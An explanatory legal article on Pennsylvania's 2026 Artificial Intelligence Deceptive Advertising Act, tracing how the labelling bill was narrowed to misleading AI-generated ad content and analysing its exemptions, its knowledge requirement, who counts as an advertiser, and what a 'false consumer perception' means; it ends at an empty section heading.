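# Pennsylvania's 2026 law on labels for AI-generated ads, and why it leaves out political ads

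## What Pennsylvania enacted and how the bill was narrowed

Pennsylvania's Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act requires advertisers to label some ads made with artificial intelligence (AI). An ad needs a label if it contains "synthetic content", meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or significantly modified, and if that content gives consumers a false impression of the nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services on offer. Text-only content is exempt. A court can fine an advertiser up to $3,000 for leaving the label out. Governor Josh Shapiro signed the Act on 22 October 2026, and it takes effect 60 days later, on 21 December, as Stanciuc reported in *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines* (2026). The law is Act 99 of 2026 and began as Senate Bill 806.

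The Act covers commercial ads, which promote goods or services for sale. Some accounts mistakenly call it a law on political ads, meaning ads run by anyone to influence an election. The Act's central sentence, which WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026) quotes in full, ties the duty to disclose AI use to "the goods or services being advertised". That wording may cover restaurants that use AI pictures of food in their ads, a practice that has angered diners in Philadelphia, but it doesn't cover a video attacking a candidate for governor, because the video offers nothing for sale.

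People could easily think the Act covers political ads. Shapiro signed it in October, twelve days before the election of 3 November 2026. Also in October, CBS News' *AI-generated political ads have appeared in Pennsylvania* (2026) covered an AI-generated attack ad from Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor. In June, the Butler radio station WISR had listed political ads among the problems behind the bill, in *State Senate Advances AI Content Disclosure Bill*. Shapiro was more accurate in his statement on the day of signing, carried by WPXI, in which he called the Act an important step and named elections among the concerns on which "we need to do more". A separate bill on deepfakes in campaign ads, House Bill 811, had gone to the Senate in 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but never became law.

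A second misunderstanding, at least as common, is to confuse the Act with an earlier, much broader proposal that would have required labels on nearly all commercial AI content. Many descriptions of the Act, including some by the people who wrote and signed it, fit that proposal instead. The legislature worked on the proposal for almost three years and then passed something narrower.

### The consumer protection law

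The broad proposal was an amendment to Pennsylvania's Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law (the "consumer protection law"), a general law against deceptive selling that dates from 1968. One section of the law lists "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the next makes them unlawful in trade or commerce. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, the list includes passing off goods as someone else's and using deceptive claims about where goods come from.

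Several parties can enforce the list. The attorney general's office has the main role and "enforces and administers" the statute, according to *Proposed Rulemaking*, a notice in the Pennsylvania Bulletin, the state's official gazette. District attorneys also have powers under it. The civil penalty is up to $1,000 per offense, or up to $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa. House passes bill requiring disclosure of AI imagery in ads* (2026). A business that ignores an injunction risks a further $5,000, and the attorney general can ask a court to bar a company from doing business in the state. A buyer who has lost money through one of the listed practices can also sue the seller. This private right of action is important in what follows because it lets buyers, not only officials, decide whether to sue.

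A law built this way is simple to extend, because its penalties, injunctions and private lawsuits apply to anything legislators add to its list of outlawed practices. The plan was to cover AI content by adding one entry to that list.

### The broad bill and the arguments over it

Rep. Chris Pielli, a Democrat from Chester County, introduced House Bill 1598 in August 2023. The version that reached the House floor in April 2024, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1598* (2024), would have added an entry against knowingly or recklessly creating, distributing or publishing "any content generated by artificial intelligence" without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. This covered text, images, audio and video, and the content did not have to be an ad or mislead anyone. The only limit was that the surrounding statute applies to trade and commerce. The entry would presumably have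 required a disclosure on a company's AI-generated blog post or product manual, but not on a family's AI-generated holiday card.

The House had already narrowed the bill's definition of AI. An earlier print of House Bill 1598 covered systems able to learn from data, as well as anything "designed to think or act like a human". The version that went to a vote covered only tools that use predictive algorithms to create new content, which excludes spam filters that the earlier definition would arguably have included.

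On 10 April 2024 the House passed the bill by 146 votes to 54. Every Democrat voted for it and the Republicans split roughly in half, according to Scolforo's Associated Press report *Pennsylvania bill would require companies to tell consumers* (2024). The vote is an imperfect measure of support for labels, because the bill had gained a second part the day before. That part stopped defendants from arguing that child sexual abuse material is lawful if AI made it, and few legislators would want to be seen opposing it.

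The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry, the state's main business lobby, opposed the labeling part of the bill but not the rest. According to Scolforo, the Chamber objected that the bill could expose businesses to civil litigation and was not limited to deceptive material. If all unlabeled AI content counts as a deceptive practice, a company can face a lawsuit over a picture that deceived nobody, possibly from a customer rather than a prosecutor. It is unclear how often such suits would have succeeded, since a private plaintiff has to show a loss, but businesses could still have had to spend money defending or settling them.

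Margaret Durkin, regional director of TechNet, a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Meta and Google, gave concrete examples of the problem. The label had to appear when the content was first shown, so she asked how a football broadcaster using AI-drawn graphics that predict the next play could know when a viewer was seeing its AI for the first time. She also asked whether a copywriter who gets help from a generative AI product would have to disclose that to the reader, and how. Both are good examples because AI has plainly generated content, the bill's wording plausibly covers it, and it is hard to say what a viewer or reader would gain from the label.

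Pielli summed up the case for the broad rule in 2024 and again in 2026 with the slogan "If it's AI, it has to say it's AI." The Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pielli’s artificial intelligence content disclosure bill approved by Pa. House* contains Pielli's fullest version of the argument. Buyers are legally expected to be on their guard, but Pielli argues that they cannot guard against misleading pictures without a way to tell photographs from fabrications, and that improvements in AI have left them without one. A label would restore that information. On this view, it matters little whether an image flatters the product, because buyers cannot consider that question until they know what kind of image it is. Pielli also hoped to curb misinformation from people who set out to fool the public, as the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pielli’s artificial intelligence content disclosure bill advances*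 records. That aim is less convincing because people who intend to deceive are the least likely to add a label, though a broad rule would at least give prosecutors a simple charge against them.

Another advantage of the broad rule is that it relies less on the advertiser's judgment. An advertiser can usually tell from its own files whether AI generated an image, but whether the image misleads is a matter of opinion. Under a narrow rule, the advertiser is the first to make that judgment about its own ad, and it has a financial interest in the answer. If it is too lenient, it leaves the label off in just the cases where a buyer would need it. The disadvantage of the broad rule is that Durkin's copywriter and everyone in the same position would have to attach notices to harmless work. The choice between the rules depends largely on which of these errors seems worse. In 2024 the Senate sent House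 Bill 1598 to its Communications and Technology Committee, which held no vote on it. That May, eight senators introduced a bill with the same broad wording, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1044* (2024). It went to the same committee and did not become law either.

### How Amendment A03233 changed the bill

Both chambers started again in the 2025–26 session. In January 2025, Pielli reintroduced the labeling language as the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 95* (2025), almost unchanged but without the part on abuse material. On 3 June 2025, Sen. Nick Pisciottano, a Democrat from Allegheny County, introduced Senate Bill 806. As introduced, it would also have amended the consumer protection law. According to the summary on the tracking site BillTrack50 (2025), it had the same definition of AI as Pielli's bill, the same ban on knowingly or recklessly publishing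 unlabeled AI content, and the same standards for the label. Four of the Senate bill's fifteen sponsors were Republicans, who held the majority in that chamber, while all 34 sponsors of House Bill 95 were Democrats.

Neither bill advanced for most of a year. In the first week of May 2026, both came out of committee with changes, within a day of each other.

Amendment A03233 narrowed Senate Bill 806. The fullest account of it is *PA Chamber memo* (Riggleman, 2026), a one-page letter in which the Chamber's lobbyist explained the reasons for supporting the amendment. The letter was sent to the Senate committee on 6 May, the day the committee voted. The amendment took the bill out of the consumer protection law and made it a separate act. It confined the bill to deceptive uses of synthetic content in advertising, clarified what the label had to be, and added exemptions. It also left enforcement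 to the attorney general and district attorneys, with penalties fixed in the act, in place of what the memo called "expansive liability" under the consumer protection law.

The amendment looks very much like a reply to the Chamber's 2024 complaints. The Chamber had objected to civil litigation and to a rule that was not limited to deceptive material. The amendment limited the rule to deceptive material and allowed only public officials to bring cases under the new act. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less to business than who could sue. The Act's maximum fine of $3,000 equals the highest ordinary penalty in the consumer protection law and is three times the usual one. Even so, Riggleman did not fully endorse the bill and told the senators that it might need further changes to make it clear and easy to apply.

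The memo is a lobbyist's document and uses a lobbyist's words, such as "workable" and "predictability", but other accounts support its substance. Sen. Tracy Pennycuick, a Montgomery County Republican and co-sponsor, described the bill in committee as covering AI ads that create "a false consumer perception" of a product, with an exception for satire, fiction and parody, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to mark AI-generated videos, images in advertisements*. LegiList's *SB 806* (2025) shows that the bill's official title also changed, from one announcing an amendment to the 1968 law to an act "providing for unfair methods of competition and for enforcement and penalties".

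The changes narrowed when the duty to label applies and who can enforce it, but they widened the range of content covered. The law now applies to content that AI has "significantly modified" as well as content it has generated, so a real photograph with heavy AI retouching can count. The rules on the label itself are largely unchanged from House Bill 1598, including the mention of brochures and point-of-sale displays, but the drafters added a requirement that the label be very hard to remove where technically feasible.

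LegiScan's *PA HB95* (2025) shows that the House Communications and Technology Committee adopted an amendment to House Bill 95 by 26 votes to 0 on 5 May, then approved the amended bill by only 14 to 12. Evidently even members who opposed the bill thought the amendment improved it. The bill also became a separate act, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency in Advertising Act, and now covered only advertising. The Pennsylvania House Democrats described its subject as ad content "generated or substantially modified by AI". But violations would still have fallen under the consumer protection law and its penalties. The Altoona Mirror noted an exemption for media companies that unknowingly run AI imagery. Businesses would have had a year to prepare, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cited the television station WFMJ.

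| Version | What needed a label | Exemptions | Who could enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 1598 (April 2024) | Any AI-generated content in trade or commerce | Media that publish in good faith | Attorney general, district attorneys, buyers who lost money | Passed the House 146–54; no Senate vote |
| Senate Bill 806 as introduced (June 2025) | The same | The same, through the consumer protection law | The same | Rewritten by Amendment A03233 |
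| House Bill 95 as passed by the House (June 2026) | Ad content that AI generated or substantially modified | Media companies that run it unknowingly | Officials and others acting under the consumer protection law | Passed the House 124–78; sent to a Senate committee |
| The Act (October 2026) | Ad content that AI generated or significantly modified, if it gives a false impression of the goods or services | Evidently fictional content; parody, satire, commentary and criticism; text alone | Attorney general and district attorneys | Passed 48–2 and 163–40; signed |

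Several public descriptions of Senate Bill 806 stayed broad even as its text narrowed. On the day of the committee vote, the Pennsylvania Senate Democrats' *AI Transparency* (2026) announced a bill requiring disclosure whenever AI generates material "used for the sale of consumer goods and services", with no mention of a false impression. WISR told listeners in June that the bill would put a disclaimer on all AI-generated content. After signing, Shapiro wrote on Facebook that "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology" would have to make this clear. WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026) contrasted his post with the narrower text. All three descriptions fairly describe the bill as Pisciottano introduced it. In the trade press, MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026) was more accurate, reporting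 that advertisers would have to disclose AI "only in some circumstances". In November, Pisciottano told WHYY that the Act did not cover "every minor digital edit".

### The final votes

The Senate passed the amended bill in June 2026 by 48 votes to 2. In the floor debate, one senator complained that the bill didn't specify what an ad's impression must be compared with to count as false. Neither chamber changed the wording in response, according to *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The bill went to the House on 12 June. Five days later, the House passed Pielli's House Bill 95 by 124 votes to 78 and sent it to the Senate, so each chamber had the other's AI advertising bill in committee for the rest of the summer.

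The House accepted the Senate's version on 7 October, passing Senate Bill 806 by 163 votes to 40, according to Stanciuc, and sent it to the governor. Less than four months earlier, the House had split much more evenly over its own version, with about twice as many members opposed. The most obvious explanation for the change is that the Senate bill didn't allow private lawsuits and required labels only on misleading ads, as businesses had wanted. But some members may have preferred a bill with Republican sponsors, or one that was sure to reach the governor because the Senate had already passed it.

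House Bill 95 seems to have ended where House Bill 1598 did. Its last recorded step on LegiScan, as of July 2026, was a referral to the Senate Communications and Technology Committee on 22 June. Pennsylvania bills lapse if they have not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year session, and this session ended on 30 November. The Senate's own bill was already law, so the chamber had little reason to take up a second one on the same subject. Pielli, or anyone else who wants a label on every AI-made ad, would have to introduce a new bill in the session that begins in January 2027.

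## Which ads and which advertisers the law reaches

The Act requires an advertiser to label an ad only if the ad contains synthetic content, no exemption covers it, it gives a false impression of the goods or services, and the advertiser acted with the required state of mind. This wording dates from 10 June 2026, when the Senate passed Senate Bill 806 as Printer's No. 1808. On 6 October the House rejected two amendments to that version, each by 100 votes to 103, according to the roll calls on the tracking site PolicyRisk.

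### Synthetic content

Anything AI generated from scratch is synthetic content. Content that a person made counts only if AI "significantly modified" it, in the wording Stanciuc quotes, and the Act apparently doesn't define "significantly".

Suppose a restaurant asks an image generator for a plate of lamb kebabs and prints the result on its menu. The picture is clearly synthetic content, but it is less clear that the menu is an ad. The Act's rules on printed labels mention brochures and point-of-sale displays, so it evidently covers some selling material inside a business. A picture menu above a counter fits that description well, but a menu that a waiter hands to a seated customer is a weaker fit.

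Diners have accused some Philadelphia restaurants of using AI pictures, and some of those restaurants have denied it, WHYY reported. An official who sued one of them would first have to show that AI made or altered the picture, and the picture alone may not be enough to prove it. Djour Philly, an Instagram personality who covers the city's restaurants, told WHYY that real and fake images were becoming impossible to tell apart.

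A cloned voice-over is also synthetic content, even if the voice belongs to a real person who agreed to the copy. If a car dealer records its owner and software uses the recording to produce radio spots in the owner's voice, AI has generated the audio. New York's law on synthetic performers doesn't apply to radio spots or podcasts, according to the National Law Review, so Pennsylvania's definition is wider here. But the dealer would need to label the spots only if the clone misled listeners about the cars or the dealer's services. Using AI to remove a hum from a genuine recording is also a modification, but hardly a significant one.

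If a manufacturer photographs a bicycle in a warehouse and uses AI to replace the background with a mountain trail, a court would probably call the change significant because AI generated most of the picture. The bicycle itself is unchanged, and few buyers would be misled about it. But replacing a parking lot with a lake in an ad for a vacation cottage changes what customers think they are paying for.

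Color correction is the most common of these edits and the hardest to classify. The bill's sponsor, Pisciottano, has said that minor edits fall outside the Act, but an edit can be measured in at least two ways: by how much of the image changes, or by how much the change would matter to a buyer. Fixing the yellow light in a photo of a sofa alters every pixel but usually makes the picture more accurate. Erasing a patch of rust from a photo of a used car could badly mislead a buyer, even though it alters very few pixels.

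The second measure suits the Act's purpose better, but it makes the word "significantly" almost redundant, because the Act has a separate test for whether the content gives a false impression. Courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, so a court might use "significantly" only to screen out routine edits and make the harder judgment under the false-impression test.

Whether the Act applies also depends on the tool used, because its definition of synthetic content mentions only AI. The campaign bill from the same session, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB811* (2025), has a similar definition but covers changes made "by algorithms, including artificial intelligence". An ordinary brightness slider runs on an algorithm, so heavy use of one could produce synthetic content under House Bill 811 but not under the Act. A retoucher who paints out the rust by hand also creates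 no synthetic content under the Act, however misleading the result. An advertiser may not know which kind of tool it has used, because photo software increasingly mixes AI functions with older ones.

### The three exemptions

The Act exempts evidently fictional content; parody, satire, commentary or criticism; and content limited to text.

The first exemption lets a brewery run an unlabeled ad in which an AI-generated dragon drinks its beer, but the fiction has to be evident. An AI-generated family praising a mattress is just as fictional, but viewers may take the family for real customers, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. The exemption is harder to apply when an ad mixes fantasy with a realistic product, such as a dragon eating a burger that AI has drawn twice as thick as the one on sale. Viewers know that the dragon is invented but may still believe the burger is accurate. A court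 could exempt the whole ad because the scene is fantasy, but it would make more sense to consider the burger separately, since otherwise an advertiser could avoid the label on any product picture by adding a fantasy character.

Most parody, satire, commentary and criticism sells nothing, so the Act wouldn't apply to it even without an exemption. A comedian's AI video mocking an airline isn't an ad for the airline. The exemption matters more for ads that borrow these forms, such as a soft-drink commercial that spoofs perfume ads. Comparative ads could cause disputes. A pizzeria that uses AI to make a rival's pizza look gray and soggy might claim that the picture is criticism. It might not need the exemption, though, because the false impression has to concern "the goods or services being advertised", and the pizzeria is advertising its own pizza. The rival would then have to rely on other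 laws.

The definition of synthetic content includes text, but the law exempts synthetic content that is limited to text. AI-written words can therefore make a label necessary only when they appear with other synthetic content, such as a picture. For example, an online ad for a factory-made quilt might pair an accurate AI-generated picture with an AI-written caption that reads "stitched by hand in Lancaster County". The caption would be exempt on its own, but because it appears with the AI picture, its false claim can make a label necessary. If the definition had left out text, the seller could have argued that the ad's only synthetic content was an accurate picture.

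It is less clear whether the law exempts an ad that pairs a real photograph of the quilt with a caption written by AI. The ad is exempt if only the synthetic content must be "limited to text", but not if the whole ad must be. Stanciuc's article describes the exemption both ways, as covering "text-only AI ads" and as covering content limited to text.

The reading that exempts the ad seems better. The exemption for text looks like an answer to Durkin's question about the copywriter. Few ads consist of words alone, so the exemption would have little effect if adding any photograph meant the ad needed a label. The Loeb & Loeb note, by the lawyer Libby O'Neill, describes the law as extending to images, video and audio and doesn't mention text, which is a reasonable practical summary if this reading is right.

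The exemption probably doesn't cover words inside a picture. An AI-generated image of a handwritten thank-you card from a customer may contain only words, but it is still an image, and the handwriting helps make it convincing.

### Who counts as an advertiser

Pielli's original bills applied to anyone who created, distributed or published AI content. The Act applies to an "advertiser", a word it apparently doesn't define, and WHYY lists who is responsible among the open questions. In ordinary usage, an advertiser is a business that promotes its own goods or services, and the Act clearly binds that business even if somebody else made the ad. A charity that uses AI pictures in an appeal for donations is also an advertiser in the everyday sense, but it probably doesn't have to label them because, like a candidate for office, it isn't offering goods or services.

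Advertising agencies are the most difficult case. An agency could argue that it only makes ads and that its client is the one advertising. But if the Act binds only the client, and the client did not know the agency used AI, nobody is liable for the missing label. A court could avoid this result by treating the agency as an advertiser too, or by attributing the agency's knowledge to the client, as courts often do when one party acts for another. New York's law is clearer. It covers businesses, "or their agents or employees", that produce or create an ad for what they sell, as the National Law Review explains. Until a Pennsylvania court rules, a client can protect itself by requiring its agency to report any use of AI.

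Broadcasters and newspapers have a stronger argument that the Act doesn't bind them, since they usually just run ads that others send them. But the Act has no exemption for media companies like the one in House Bill 95. New York's law also has an express safe harbor for newspapers, magazines, television networks, streaming services and billboard operators if they did not create the ad.

Pennsylvania's legislators probably saw no need to exempt the media once the duty fell on advertisers alone, though a lawyer could argue from the omission that they meant to include the media. The required state of mind gives the media some further protection. In 2024 Pielli said that the words "knowingly or recklessly" in that year's bill would help news organizations that published AI content unwittingly (Fortune, 2024). A television station would still be an advertiser when it promoted its own programs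 or services. If it produced a commercial for a local car dealer, its position would be much like an agency's.

Online platforms can make the same argument as broadcasters. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act also shields them from most state-law claims over content that other people supply. Both defenses are weaker if the platform's own software changes the ad. Suppose a shop uploads an accurate photo of a tent, and the platform's AI tool automatically puts the tent on a snowy summit, where the real tent would fail. The platform made the misleading change but isn't selling the tent, and the shop that is advertising it may never have seen the altered version.

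California's Senate Bill 1050, in a version the state Assembly analyzed before the final one, had a separate definition for ad distributors, including platforms, publishers and advertising networks. It excluded any that could not remove an ad or stop showing it. No published account of Pennsylvania's Act describes a comparable category, so a platform's position depends on how broadly a court interprets the word "advertiser".

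Influencers fit the ordinary meaning of "advertiser" better than broadcasters do. An influencer who takes a restaurant's money to post its AI-generated food pictures is personally recommending the food and usually decides what the post looks like. The restaurant is certainly an advertiser, and a court could easily find that the influencer is one too. An unpaid reviewer who posts the same pictures is probably not advertising, and could also rely on the exemption for commentary. A paid influencer might claim that exemption by calling the post a review, but a court would have good reason to reject the argument, because it would let restaurants avoid labels by paying for reviews instead of ads. Djour Philly avoids the problem by refusing restaurant advertising that contains AI-generated images.

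### What the advertiser has to know

According to Stanciuc, the Act forbids advertisers to "knowingly, recklessly or wilfully" run a misleading synthetic ad without a label. Any one of the three is enough, so an official needs to prove only recklessness. Pennsylvania's criminal code describes recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Act's penalties are civil, but a court would probably start from a similar definition. An advertiser who carelessly failed to notice the risk would not have broken the law. New York's law is more lenient because it requires actual knowledge that the ad contains a synthetic performer. An advertiser who strongly suspects that a picture came from AI and decides not to ask has a better defense there than in Pennsylvania.

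It is unclear which facts these words apply to. On the narrowest reading, an advertiser only has to know that it is running the ad. Almost every advertiser knows that, so the Act would effectively have no knowledge requirement. A court is more likely to require that the advertiser knew of, or consciously ignored, the risk that the content came from AI.

It is less clear whether the advertiser must also have been aware of the false impression. A furniture store might know that AI made its picture of a sofa but sincerely believe the picture is accurate, when the real fabric is much coarser. That belief is a defense if the law requires the store to be aware of the false impression, but not if the store need only be aware that AI was used. The first reading is fairer to honest sellers but would make cases harder to win, because officials would need evidence of what the store thought about the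 picture.

A pottery shop in Scranton might license a stock picture of hand-thrown mugs to advertise its factory-made ones, without knowing that AI made the picture. The picture is still synthetic content, because the definition depends on how the picture was made, not on what the shop knew. No exemption applies, and the ad gives a false impression of the mugs. The shop's liability under the Act therefore depends on its state of mind.

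If the library presented the image as a photograph, named a photographer and gave no hint of AI, the shop neither knew the truth nor ignored an obvious risk. It owes no fine under the Act, though it may still have broken the consumer protection law by passing off factory mugs as handmade. If the library had tagged the image as AI-generated, an owner who read the tag acted knowingly, while one who missed it was perhaps only careless, unless they knew that the library sold many AI images and chose not to check. If a customer later points out that one mug's handle passes through its rim, and the owner leaves the ad running without looking into it, the owner is then consciously ignoring a risk.

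The image library probably isn't responsible for the shop's ad, because it isn't advertising mugs. But it sells pictures and advertises them on its website, so it may have a problem of its own if it knowingly offers an AI-generated image as a photograph. Doing so gives its customers a false impression of the origin of the product itself.

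## What counts as a false consumer perception

The Act requires a label only when an advertiser uses synthetic content "in a manner that creates a false consumer perception", and the perception must concern "the nature, origin or authenticity of the goods or services being advertised". In a note for Loeb & Loeb on 23 October 2026, the day after the governor signed the Act, Libby O'Neill pointed out that this wording does not settle whether an AI-made picture of a product is misleading simply because AI made it.

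Suppose a bakery advertises with an AI-generated picture of a cake that looks just like the cakes it sells. Many customers will wrongly assume that the picture is a photograph, but they will still have an accurate idea of what the cakes look like. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the bakery must label the picture.

### Nature, origin and authenticity

The Act apparently doesn't define these three words, so a court would start with their ordinary meanings. A product's nature is what kind of thing it is. If a shop sells vinyl jackets and its AI-generated pictures show them with the grain and creases of leather, customers get a false idea of the jackets' nature. A tutoring company could likewise mislead customers about the nature of its service by advertising with AI-generated scenes of a teacher sitting beside a child when it offers only a chatbot.

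It is less clear whether a product's nature includes its quality, because other advertising laws list the two separately. The federal Lanham Act, which lets companies sue competitors over false advertising, covers the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods. Pennsylvania's consumer protection law covers false claims about ingredients and benefits in one entry and false claims about quality or grade in another. A burger chain with an AI picture of an unusually plump burger could argue that the picture exaggerates the burger's quality but not its nature, since the product is still a burger. A court would probably reject that argument, because exaggerating quality is one of the most common ways for a picture to mislead, and a law on deceptive ads that ignored it would be of little use. Still, the legislature's choice of a shorter list than those in the other laws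 gives the argument some support.

A product's origin is where it comes from or who made it. A company that imports its honey would mislead customers about the honey's origin if it advertised with an AI-generated beekeeper on a Pennsylvania farm. The wording refers to the origin of the product, so the picture's origin matters only when the picture itself is for sale, as in a stock image library.

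Authenticity usually means that a thing is genuine. A dealer who photographs a plain baseball and uses AI to add a famous player's signature misleads buyers about the ball's authenticity. The word can also refer to whether the thing in the picture exists. An online shop might show an AI-generated teapot, take orders for it and send out something else. Buyers would have wrongly believed that the pictured teapot existed. The case for labeling the bakery's accurate picture depends largely on stretching this second sense a little further.

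The three categories overlap. If a shop uses AI to give a machine-made print the brushstrokes of an original oil by a local painter, it misleads buyers about all three, although an official would need to prove only one. Some deceptive AI content falls outside all of them, though. An AI-generated crowd outside a store exaggerates how popular a sale is, and AI-generated pictures of nearly empty shelves might rush customers into buying. Both are misleading, but customers still have an accurate idea of the goods.

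### The broad and narrow readings

O'Neill describes two ways to read the word "false". On the broad reading, an advertiser has to disclose AI whenever it uses AI to depict a product. On the narrow reading, it has to disclose AI only if the ad also misrepresents the product in some way beyond using AI to depict it. The bakery needs a label only on the broad reading. O'Neill finds that the text doesn't clearly suggest a broad rule, but doesn't choose between the two readings.

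The best textual argument for the broad reading is that people treat photographs as evidence. Someone who sees a realistic picture of a cake assumes that a baker made the cake and someone photographed it. If neither happened, the viewer has a false belief about the authenticity of what the ad shows. The Act also refers to a "perception", which fits an impression that viewers form themselves, even if the advertiser has claimed nothing.

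Federal law offers some support for this way of thinking. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled on a Colgate-Palmolive shaving cream commercial in which a razor seemed to shave sandpaper clean. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court held that hiding the mock-up was deceptive even if the cream could shave real sandpaper, because viewers thought they were watching proof. But the Court did not object to replacing ice cream, which melts under studio lights, with mashed potatoes, so long as the ad didn't use the potatoes to prove how good the ice cream was. The bakery's picture falls between these examples because it is meant to look appetizing, but customers also rely on it to learn what they will get.

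The textual argument for the narrow reading is simpler. The false perception has to be about the goods, and the bakery's customers have no false beliefs about its cakes. Legislators could have written "the authenticity of the content" to cover accurate pictures. The words "in a manner that" also imply that some uses of synthetic content are harmless. On the broad reading, almost every realistic AI picture of a product would need a label, and legislators could more easily have written a law requiring labels on AI pictures of products.

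The broad argument is stronger when an ad offers one particular item. A buyer assumes that the picture in a used-car listing shows the car for sale. If the dealer had AI generate the picture from a description, the model and color may be right, but the buyer wrongly believes that they have seen the car's condition. That is a mistake about the car as well as the picture. Whether the picture is real matters much less for canned soup, because a buyer doesn't care which can was photographed. A court could therefore require labels on AI pictures of used cars, houses and antiques without requiring them on every AI product picture.

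The Act's title slightly favors the narrow reading, and Pennsylvania courts may consider a statute's title when they interpret it. The agenda of the Senate Communications and Technology Committee's *Meeting to consider SB 806 and SR 244* (2026) shows that the amendment considered that day created the name "Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act". House Bill 95, which covered AI ad content whether or not it misled anyone, had "Transparency" in its title instead. But the word "deceptive" doesn't settle the question, because passing off an AI picture as a photograph can itself be seen as deceptive.

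The exemptions are better evidence for the broad reading. Content that is evidently fictional seldom misleads anyone about a product, so it would hardly need an exemption under the narrow reading. It would need one under the broad reading, because a fantasy scene may still contain an AI picture of the beer or burger on sale. The exemption for text also supports the broad reading. Leaving out text makes sense if the legislature was concerned that people mistake AI images and recordings for real ones, since text can't be mistaken for either. It is an odd choice if the concern was misrepresentation, because AI-written lies about a product can mislead buyers as badly as any picture. However, drafters often try to reassure critics or avoid free speech challenges by adding exemptions that aren't strictly necessary, and the exemption for text may have been a concession to businesses that use AI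 to write copy.

The drafting history is the best evidence for the narrow reading. Earlier bills, such as the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *SB1044*, required a label on all AI-generated content, and so did Senate Bill 806 until Amendment A03233 narrowed it. In the letter supporting the amendment, Riggleman said the bill's goal was to deal with deceptive uses of synthetic content "that could mislead consumers". If every AI picture of a product now needs a label, the amendment narrowed the bill much less than the Chamber thought.

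This history doesn't completely rule out the broad reading, because even on that reading the amendment narrowed the bill by limiting it to advertising, leaving out AI content that doesn't depict the product, and exempting fiction and text. The history shows that legislators abandoned a rule for all AI content, but it is weaker evidence about accurate pictures of products, which nobody seems to have discussed separately.

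### Whether the narrow reading leaves the label anything to do

O'Neill's note also provides material for an argument against the narrow reading. An ad that misrepresents a product is probably already illegal under Pennsylvania's false advertising law and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. Adding an AI label doesn't make such an ad legal, and because the 2026 Act preserves all other legal remedies, the advertiser can still face a case under those older laws. The narrow reading would therefore probably require labels only on ads that are already illegal, and the legislature presumably wanted the label to do more than that.

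The claim that such ads are already illegal is mostly right. Pennsylvania's consumer protection law has a catch-all against "any other fraudulent" or deceptive conduct. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court held that a seller can violate it without intending to deceive anyone, or even being careless. That makes the older law stricter than the Act, which requires at least recklessness. Writing about companies that falsely advertise their products as using AI, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) adds that competitors can sue under the Lanham Act and that nearly every state has its own consumer protection statute.

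This coverage has small gaps. Under Section 5, the Federal Trade Commission asks whether a misleading claim is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The Act's trigger doesn't mention materiality. If an AI picture made a company's birdseed look darker than it is, buyers would have a slightly false idea of the product, but few would care. The commission would have no case, while the Act might still require a label. Officials seem unlikely to pursue something so minor, so the gap probably matters little in practice.

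Other specialists in advertising law rightly agree that labels don't cure deception. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, from BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for American advertisers, explains that a disclosure can clarify a claim but can't "cure deception" or contradict the ad's main message. In the vinyl jacket example, a buyer can learn from the label that the picture contains AI-generated content, but not that it makes vinyl look like leather. The buyer may still believe the jacket is leather, since AI can also make an accurate picture of a leather jacket.

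But a label does correct the false belief that a picture is a photograph, which is the only thing the bakery's customers had got wrong. The strongest practical reason to prefer the broad reading is that it would put labels on the ads where they work best. On the narrow reading, a label could still help by making buyers more suspicious. Someone considering the jacket might ask the shop what it is made of or look for a customer's photograph, though it is uncertain how many buyers would do so.

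The clause preserving other remedies also fits the broad reading, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems. It confirms that an advertiser can't use the label as a defense. It also suggests that legislators expected the Act to overlap with other laws, since they would have had little reason to preserve other remedies against misleading AI ads if they had thought no other law applied to them. But on the broad reading, the bakery would only have to add its label, while the jacket shop could add one and still face a case over the leather.

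Even if the older laws already ban every ad that the narrow reading covers, a separate duty to label would make more penalties available. Officials can collect civil penalties under the consumer protection law only for willful violations, but a court can fine an advertiser under the Act for recklessness. An official could also bring both claims over the same ad. The Act would then add a penalty for deceiving people with AI, much as many states punish a robbery more severely if the robber had a gun. That is a reasonable aim for a legislature worried about how easy AI has made it to fake a product.

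On the narrow reading, however, the Act would be an awkward way to pursue that aim. To obey it, an advertiser would have to recognize that its ad misleads customers, leave the misleading part in and attach a label. An honest advertiser would fix the picture instead, and a dishonest one would be foolish to add a label that draws attention to the problem and provides no defense. The Act would therefore produce few labels and would mainly discourage misleading pictures or punish advertisers afterwards.

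Pennsylvania courts presume that the legislature wants every part of a statute to have some effect. The narrow reading meets that standard, though barely, and statutes often overlap. The broad reading has a redundancy problem too. It would cover any realistic AI picture of a product, however accurate, so the word "false" would add very little. The argument is therefore better evidence that the legislature wrote a weak law than that the narrow reading is wrong.

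### What the sponsors and the governor said

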